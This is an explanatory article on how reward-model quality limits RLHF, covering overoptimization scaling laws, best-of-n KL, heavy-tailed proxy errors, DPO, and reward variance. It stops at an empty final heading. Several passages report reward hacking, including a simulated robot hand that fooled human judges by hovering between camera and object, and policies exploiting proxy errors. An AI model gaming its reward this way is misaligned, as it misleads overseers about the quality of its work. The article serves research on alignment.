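# Reward model quality as the limit on reinforcement learning from human feedback: ensembles, step-level scoring and repeated retraining

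## How reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a machine-learning system when nobody can write down a formula for good output. People compare samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system is then trained to produce output that the second model predicts people will prefer. The standard form dates from a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Within a few years, researchers had applied it to language models, and by 2023 it was the main way developers adjusted large language models before release. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as examples. Developers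 now combine RLHF with other techniques. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training that follows a model's first pass over general text as a chain of stages that includes RLHF, imitation of good examples, training against automatic checks and transfer from stronger models.

The second model, which predicts the verdicts, is the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. A higher number is supposed to mean that people would like the response better.

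In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses. Training shifts probability from some responses to others based on the reward model's scores.

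### From demonstrations to comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT, built from the language model GPT-3, is a convenient example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the size of each training stage. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that the contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts.

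Collecting more good answers for the model to copy is expensive, and some qualities are hard to teach this way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress that a single correct response can't easily capture politeness, tone or harmlessness. Most people find it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

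The second stage collects comparisons, which for InstructGPT covered 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Ouyang and colleagues removed its last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single score. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters throughout, even for a policy of 175 billion, because training at the larger size could be unstable.

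A ranking contains no scores, though, and something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives responses A and B to the same prompt the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts about a 73% chance that a person will pick A. That probability would be 50% if the scores were equal and about 95% if A scored 3 points higher than B.

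Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the verdicts in the data as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

averaged over all the pairs. In the example, if the contractor did choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the contractor chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction to the two scores is almost three times as strong. Over many pairs the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data as closely as the model can manage.

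The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would predict the same 73 percent, so comparisons cannot establish what a score of 1.2 means in absolute terms. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting all scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

### Training the policy against the score

The third stage used another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with better-than-expected scores more probable. "Proximal" means that the algorithm limits each update to keep the new policy close to the previous one.

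Score alone is not quite what PPO maximizes. In an earlier project on summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and InstructGPT kept it. For prompt x and response y the reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the supervised model it started as, and β sets how much the penalty counts. Say that the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to give a certain response, and that β is 0.1. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3, and a score of 1.2 shrinks to a reward of 0.9. The average of that log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they part; with natural logarithms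 its unit is the nat. (The InstructGPT objective also has a term that keeps up the policy's probability for ordinary pretraining text, since RLHF on its own had lowered results on some public benchmarks.)

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

How much weight the score carries, even with the penalty in place, comes out of the algebra. The policy that maximizes this reward exactly has a known form, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write as

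π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its score divided by β. With β at 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by one point gains a factor of e^10, about 22,000, over an equally good response with a correct score. PPO only approximates this optimum, but the formula suggests that training tends to amplify errors in the score.

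The penalty does not reliably limit the harm from the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a theoretical paper, shows that the outcome depends on how those errors are distributed. If very large errors are sufficiently rare (a light-tailed distribution), loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If enormous overestimates are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the model they started from.

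### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and involves no further training of the policy. The policy generates n responses to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the one with the highest score is kept. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost in human preference. However, each answer takes n times as much compute to generate.

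Best-of-n appeals to experimenters because they can calculate how far it moves from the original policy. The standard expression is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, log 16 is 2.77 and 15/16 is 0.94, so the divergence is about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000, it is only about 5.9 nats.

The formula can be derived from each response's rank under the reward model, expressed as the fraction u of the original policy's responses that score lower. For a single random response, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n responses, u has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density under the density itself, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

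OpenAI explains KL divergence with a comparison. If one draws samples from the original policy until one falls in a chosen set, the divergence is minus the log of the probability of that set. A divergence of 1.84 nats therefore corresponds to accepting only responses from a set that the original policy hits about 16 percent of the time. In that sense, the KL divergence measures how much optimization has taken place, regardless of how well the score reflects the quality of the responses.

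Beirami and colleagues prove that the result, which researchers quoted as exact for years, is only an upper bound, because the argument with ranks assumes that no two samples coincide. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. At most, best-of-n can always return the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The gap is small for long free-form text, where any particular response is very improbable, but it may not be small for short answers.

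They also show that best-of-n can beat the original policy in at most n/(n + 1) of head-to-head comparisons, or about 94 percent for n = 16. These comparisons are scored by the reward function itself, and a person might judge them differently.

KL figures for best-of-n and PPO are not interchangeable. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at equal average reward, people judged summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point.

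The reward model described so far gives one score to a finished response, which makes it an outcome reward model (ORM). A process reward model (PRM) instead scores each step of a solution, which requires training labels for the steps.

### Why the reward model may be the limit

Once the third stage begins, the policy learns about human preferences only through the reward model. The contractors' demonstrations shaped its starting point, and their comparisons shaped the reward model, but no person looks at the responses that the policy tries out during training. If the reward model prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, PPO will make confident wrong answers more common, and nothing inside the loop will register a mistake. (Some methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, which Liu and colleagues also cover, adjusts the policy on the comparisons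 themselves.)

This argument suggests that the reward model may be a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the reward model limits results in practice. Early results were very good. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models picked the contractor's choice 72.4 percent of the time for contractors whose judgements they had trained on, and 69.6 percent of the time for other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other only 72.6 percent of the time, so the reward models had little room to improve on this measure. But most of the comparisons involved responses from supervised models, before any optimization against a score, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a reward model judges the responses of an optimized policy.

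*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) relates this problem to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people care about, and the paper discusses four ways a proxy can fail, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional case, the score is quality plus random noise, so choosing high scores partly selects for noise. If the noise varies as much as quality does and both follow a bell curve, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This slows improvement but doesn't reverse it. In the extremal case, quality can fall because optimization reaches responses outside the range of the training data, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds. The causal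 case involves features that accompany quality but don't produce it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information. In the adversarial case, the policy actively manipulates the score, which Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak to do. They use "overoptimization" for the stage at which further optimization harms true quality, and they measured where it begins.

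Errors in the reward model's scores come from four sources. First, the training comparisons are few relative to what the model must learn from them, and adding more helps slowly. Stiennon and colleagues, with about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, found that doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percent. Second, the human judges are noisy and sometimes mistaken, since they work in haste, lose concentration or face answers too hard for them to assess. Third, the reward model has limited capacity, and in the same experiments doubling its size raised accuracy by about 1.8 percent. Fourth, optimization produces responses unlike those in the training data, so the reward model must extrapolate to score them.

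More data, a bigger model or fresher samples can bring a reward model closer to its labels, but they do not correct labels that human judges got wrong. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a simulated robotic hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the viewer and the object, where the judges could not tell this apart from grasping. Giving judges more time does not always help. In another study Casper and colleagues cite, people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with no time limit. When judges make the same mistake, adding more judges does not average it out.

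## Measuring the ceiling with a stand-in for human judges

To find the point at which a rising score stops meaning better responses, experimenters have to measure true quality at many stages of optimization and for many reward models. The differences are small, so each measurement takes a lot of labels, and paying people for all of them would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. Scoring a response with this gold reward model costs almost nothing, so the experimenters know the "true" quality of everything the policy produces.

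The rest of the setup follows ordinary RLHF. The policy produced pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the response with the higher gold score was always labeled the winner. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 such comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. The researchers then optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores so that one unit is one standard deviation.

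One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a proxy of 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on single prompts are erratic, though, and a regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

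### The two overoptimization laws

On average, the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that links the gold score to how far the policy has moved. They measured the distance as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and settled on one formula for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

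reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy's data. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight β in the PPO reward. Roughly, α sets how much quality each unit of distance adds, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several shapes and keeping the ones that fitted, not by deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it predicted their later measurements well, up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

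The top of each curve is the ceiling for that proxy: no amount of further optimization by the same method yields better true quality. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1. At that distance the bracket in the formula shrinks to just β, so the peak lies at

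d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β · exp(α/β − 1).

As a made-up example, suppose that α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples per prompt. It falls to 0.6 at d = 3 (9 nats, or about 22,000 samples) and to 0 at d = 4 (16 nats), which is no better than a single random response.

For reinforcement learning, if α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at about 1.48 when d = e², or about 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55 nats. The score returns to 0 at about 400 nats.

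The large gap in nats between the two examples matches the experiment, where PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step changes the policy produced by the previous step, and PPO's KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO began with a wider gap between the two scores but reached a somewhat higher gold score at its peak.

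### What moved the peak

Larger reward models raised the ceiling. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for every proxy, and only β fell with size. A modest fall in β raises the peak gold score considerably because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the peak by about a quarter, from 1.48 to about 1.86.

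More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimizing against them brought little improvement. Larger reward models didn't need noticeably less data to pass the threshold, which surprised the experimenters because it contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

Training the reward model on new comparisons helped much more than repeating the same ones. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the test loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes as many training steps as the four passes, reduced it to 0.655 and led to substantially better gold scores after optimization.

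The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion. As expected, the larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization. It did not exploit the proxy's errors sooner, though a more capable policy might be expected to. Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is thin evidence about stronger models, because the comparison covers only two sizes and neither is large by later standards.

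The penalty for moving away from the starting policy was a disappointment. All the main PPO runs had a penalty of zero. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL but the same gold score. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop at an earlier point on the same curve, much as if someone had ended the run sooner. Stopping early is useful if one knows where the peak is, but it doesn't make the peak any higher. They warn that this result could depend heavily on training settings. (Penalties combined with several reward models are a different case, which comes up below.)

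### Why random noise cannot explain the fall

In the regressional case of Goodhart's law, the proxy score is X + Z, where X is the gold score and Z is independent noise. If both follow bell curves, the average gold score among responses with proxy score s is

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the slope of an ordinary regression line, which is the covariance of the gold and proxy scores divided by the variance of the proxy score. The covariance is Var(X) because the noise is independent of quality.

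If the variance of the noise is a hundred times that of quality, each extra point of proxy score still corresponds to roughly a hundredth of a point of real quality. This fraction is always positive, so under this model the average gold score always rises with the proxy score.

The measured curves do come down, so ordinary noise can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues suggest that noise accounts for the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal failures, where optimization pushes responses outside the range on which the proxy was trained. That would explain why larger reward models, which may score unfamiliar responses more accurately, had lower β. Gao and colleagues didn't test this interpretation of the curves separately.

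Noise can do more harm if it doesn't follow a bell curve. The result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can earn enormous reward with no gain in quality rests on heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. The proof is easy to follow with an example. Start with the original policy and raise the probability of responses with an error above t to 1/t, leaving the rest almost as they were. The average proxy score goes up by at least about one point, because an error of size t or more now turns up one time in t. The cost in KL is approximately

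(1/t) · log[1 / (t · P)],

where P is the original probability of such an error.

Let t be 1,000. The KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.014 nats if P falls off as 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, and about 0.99 nats if P falls off as e^(−t). With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows, so a policy can gain an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying close to its starting point and incurring almost no KL penalty. The policy behaves as before 999 times out of 1,000, so its average quality stays about the same, provided that quality itself has no heavy tail.

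The two reward models that *Catastrophic Goodhart* examines, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, appear not to have such tails. Most of their score distributions looked close to a bell curve, though one set, from random strings of tokens, was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found nothing alarming. The best string it found was so improbable that a policy using it 1 percent of the time would need more than 13 nats of KL divergence to gain less than 0.03 points of reward. No search can cover all possible strings, so very large errors might still exist.

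*Catastrophic Goodhart* also proves that light-tailed errors, if independent of quality, allow quality to rise without limit. The overoptimization curves contradict that, and the paper attributes the discrepancy to errors that are not independent of quality. The responses that a reward model overrates most may be bad for the same reasons that it overrates them. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality don't guarantee that quality will keep rising. If the proxy scores very good and very bad responses correctly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones, the highest scores will go almost entirely to mediocre responses overrated by chance, and stricter selection will not bring the excellent ones back. The paper leaves open another possibility, that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the public ones don't.

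### How much the data can buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offered one in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, in nats, the gain in true quality grows as

√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the KL budget K and log M sets the limit. With plenty of data, the gain grows with the square root of K, as it does at first in the best-of-n law. Once K passes log M, further optimization produces no further gain.

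The theory behind this is a simple selection problem. There is a large stock of possible responses, and the true quality of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of them suitable as answers. The policy sees the results of M comparisons, whose pairs someone picked without knowing the qualities, and then chooses a suitable response. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

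σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The KL part of the bound starts from the policy before optimization, whose choices are unrelated to quality. A general inequality limits how far an average can move when a distribution changes by K nats. For any positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The second term comes from the bell curve. The inequality holds for every t, and its right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a bound of σ√(2K).

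For the data part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about any others, so choosing a response outside the data yields average quality μ, which is no gain. At most, a policy can pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, of which there are about 2pM on average. The expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a slightly more careful version of that argument gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This limit holds however well the reward model is trained, because it applies to anything a policy could learn from the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that achieve the same rate of growth, up to constant factors, with both exact and noisy labels.

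Ignoring constants, going from 30,000 to 300,000 labelled examples raises the data-limited gain by a factor of √(ln 300,000 / ln 30,000) = √(12.6/10.3), or about 1.11. Labelling therefore costs ten times as much for an 11 percent improvement in quality. With the constants included, the increase can be larger. If only one response in a thousand suits a given prompt (p = 0.001), it is about 25 percent. In both cases, each further tenfold increase in data adds less than the one before, and justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimization, since ln 10 is about 2.3.

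To test the law, Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, made 300 comparisons for each, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. On 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, they looked for the value of n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score and examined how that peak depended on M.

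For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3 percent for one based on √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. This is good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact form. A curve in log M did almost as well for the same proxy, at 99.0 percent, and did very slightly better when the labels were noisy. √log M had a statistically significant advantage for the two larger proxies trained on exact labels. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because if the gain grew with log M itself, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would add about 22 percent, again ignoring constants.

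The mathematical model also differs from the experiment. In the model, the data contain no information about the quality of a response that nobody compared. But a real reward model generalizes, and every prompt in the test was new to it. The fraction p is meant to be a simplified representation of this overlap between prompts. Quality doesn't quite follow a bell curve either, since the gold scores were skewed toward the low side in all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues checked.

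They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning, instead of training a policy. The theory also assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover retraining in rounds, where fresh comparisons come from the current policy's responses.

Even so, the law fits the small gains in accuracy that Stiennon and colleagues got from doubling their human comparisons.

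### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

If the trouble comes from optimizing against a flawed reward model, one might hope to avoid it by not having one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one such method. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

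Here β is again the penalty weight. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss in terms of the policy alone, because the last term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The policy therefore also serves as the reward model, with its probabilities relative to the starting model's as the score.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same pattern with DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantity. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven penalty weights for each method. GPT-4 judged how often the resulting summaries beat the ones in the dataset, and this win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew. With a weak penalty, the model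 was often at its best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse over the rest of the pass.

The reinforcement learning law from the gold-model experiment fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted them about as well.

Model size mattered more here than policy size had in the gold-model experiment. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In DPO one network is both policy and reward model, so this may be the familiar benefit of a larger reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the smaller models relied more on length as a sign of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

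This happens even though nothing in the training samples new responses and scores them. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers. One judge prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. If the starting model found the first two equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they stay equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50 percent meets that condition, but so does one that gives each of them 1 percent and the third answer 98 percent. A language model has an astronomical number of such unjudged answers, and in small simulated tasks all three methods moved a good deal of probability onto them.

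### What a simulated judge can show about people

All of these experiments used a model as the final judge, so their curves may not reflect human preferences. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by running the same training methods twice, once with simulated judges and once with people, who supplied about 10,000 comparisons and evaluated the results. The two versions ranked the methods almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (0.94 counting only the models trained for the study). Training on human labels also produced overoptimization, so the fall in quality is not just a result of simulation.

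The same project also shows how a simulation can go wrong. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human judges 65 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66 percent). Yet when Dubois and colleagues trained on its labels, the overoptimization disappeared. They could reproduce it only by imitating human inconsistency, using 13 different simulated judges and randomly reversing 25 percent of the labels. Matching the average rate of human agreement was not enough, because the way judges disagree also affects what a reward model learns.

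Overoptimization appeared even though the gold model's labels had no noise, so noise isn't necessary for it, at least with small proxies. (The reward models in *AlpacaFarm* had 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest proxy in the gold-model experiment.) But the location and height of the peak could well be different with human labels, so the simulated curves aren't a reliable guide to how many nats are safe.

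Results with human judges may also differ because Gao and colleagues built the gold model and all the proxies from the same GPT-3 family. They caution that reward models may resemble one another in ways that they do not resemble people. A proxy might learn a related model's preferences more easily than a person's, which would make the simulated ceiling too high. The newer test by Aouad and colleagues reduces this worry somewhat by using a Llama judge and Qwen proxies.

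No experiment of this design can measure the harm from mistakes by the human judges themselves. The gold score is correct by definition, so a bad response counts as good if the gold model scores it highly. For the riddle about holes and water, the proxy had 30,000 responses to choose from and picked a sentence describing a pothole as a weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for "A sponge", so the experiment counted it as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because in practice the labels people give can also differ from what they actually want, and this second gap can cause overoptimization of its own. The ratings behind a GPT-4o update had this effect in April 2025.

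## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

In the gold-model experiments, larger reward models trained on more comparisons gave better results after optimization. Developers who want to rank finished reward models without training a policy against each one usually compare their accuracy. They take pairs of responses that the reward model did not train on and for which the better response is known, and count how often the reward model gives the better one a higher score. Ouyang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 72.4 percent for InstructGPT, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

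If r is the reward model's score and g is true quality, then

accuracy = the share of pairs (A, B) in which r(A) − r(B) has the same sign as g(A) − g(B).

Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, so a reward model that scores the better response 0.01 points higher is exactly as accurate as one that scores it 10 points higher. The size of the gap doesn't matter for best-of-n, which also uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that orders every pair correctly will always pick the best of the n responses. Reinforcement learning, however, also uses the size of the gaps between scores.

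### How score gaps drive training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Their argument starts from the policy gradient, the direction in which PPO and similar algorithms adjust the policy's parameters. Leaving out the KL penalty, it is

gradient = average over the policy's responses y of [r(x, y) − r̄(x)] · ∇ log π(y|x),

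where r̄(x) is the policy's average score on prompt x and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes response y more probable. Training pushes responses that score above average up and the others down, in proportion to their distance from the average. If all the responses that the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, there is almost no push.

The reward variance is the average squared distance between a response's score and r̄(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the gradient is at most the typical length of ∇ log π times the square root of the reward variance.

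Low variance makes the gradient small at the start of training. Razin and colleagues show that it also keeps the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. For an ordinary language model, the minimum time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes that minimum ten times as long.

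For example, suppose a policy gives three responses with equal probability, and their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0. A "flat" reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. It ranks all three pairs correctly, but the variance of its scores is only about 0.00007. A "steep" reward model scores them 1, 0 and 0.1. It ranks the last two in the wrong order, so its accuracy is two out of three, and the variance of its scores is about 0.20.

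If each response has its own adjustable parameter, one training step with a step size of 1 changes that parameter by the response's probability times its score minus the average score. For the best response, the change is 0.01/3 under the flat model and 0.63/3 under the steep one. After this step, the best response has a probability of 33.4 percent under the flat model and 40.7 percent under the steep one. Average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.501 with the flat model and to 0.553 with the steep one. However, the steep model's mistake makes the worst response slightly more probable than the middle one.

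More training with the flat model would not necessarily produce as good a policy as the steep one does. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the best response a probability of only 37 percent under the flat model, compared with over 99.9 percent under the steep one.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. Imagine a reward model that gives one excellent response a high score and every other response the same low score. A policy that sometimes produces the excellent response will learn quickly from it. For a policy that almost never does, the variance is close to zero and there is almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem: for some pairs of reward models, which one trains faster depends on the starting policy. (This theorem and the one about perfect accuracy assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, which no real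 language model has.)

### Experiments with a flattened gold model

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model called ArmoRM as the gold standard and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model as the policy. They trained five proxy reward models on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The proxies differed in the share of their training pairs that came from the policy itself, which was 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent. The other pairs were UltraFeedback's own, written by other models. The researchers made a sixth reward model, perfectly accurate but flat, by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts.

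They put all the scores on the same overall scale before training. The reward variance is then the fraction of the total variation that lies between responses to the same prompt, the only part the policy gradient can use. It was 0.63 for the proxy trained entirely on the policy's own responses, 0.31 for the one trained on none of them, 0.26 for ArmoRM and 0.11 for the flattened version.

As predicted, true quality rose much more slowly with the flattened model than with the less accurate proxies. For roughly the first full pass over the training prompts, one proxy even did better than ArmoRM, although quality was measured by ArmoRM's own scores. That advantage disappeared with longer training, as quality under the proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also generally reached a given quality with less KL divergence.

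Halfway through that first pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the proxy score used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the gain in true quality. That negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because only six were tested and one was built to be accurate but have low reward variance. In three repeats with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true quality was only 0.26 to 0.41. Reward variance predicts how fast the proxy score will rise much better than it predicts whether the policy will improve.

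It also mattered whose responses were used to measure accuracy. The proxy trained on none of the policy's responses was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback's pairs, at 76 percent, and the least accurate on the policy's own, at 59 percent. The proxy trained only on the policy's responses was 63 percent accurate on UltraFeedback's pairs and 66 percent accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models accurate only on other models' text trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

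In another experiment, they trained six policies against four public reward models. The table gives the gain in true quality and, in brackets, each reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test.

| Policy | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | RM-Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
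| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

RM-Gemma had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and never gave the best result. A different reward model worked best for each small policy. For the larger policies, the reward model with the best RewardBench score came first in all three comparisons, though the last was too close to call. The evidence that different policies need different reward models is therefore weaker than the theorem might suggest.

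### Dividing by the standard deviation

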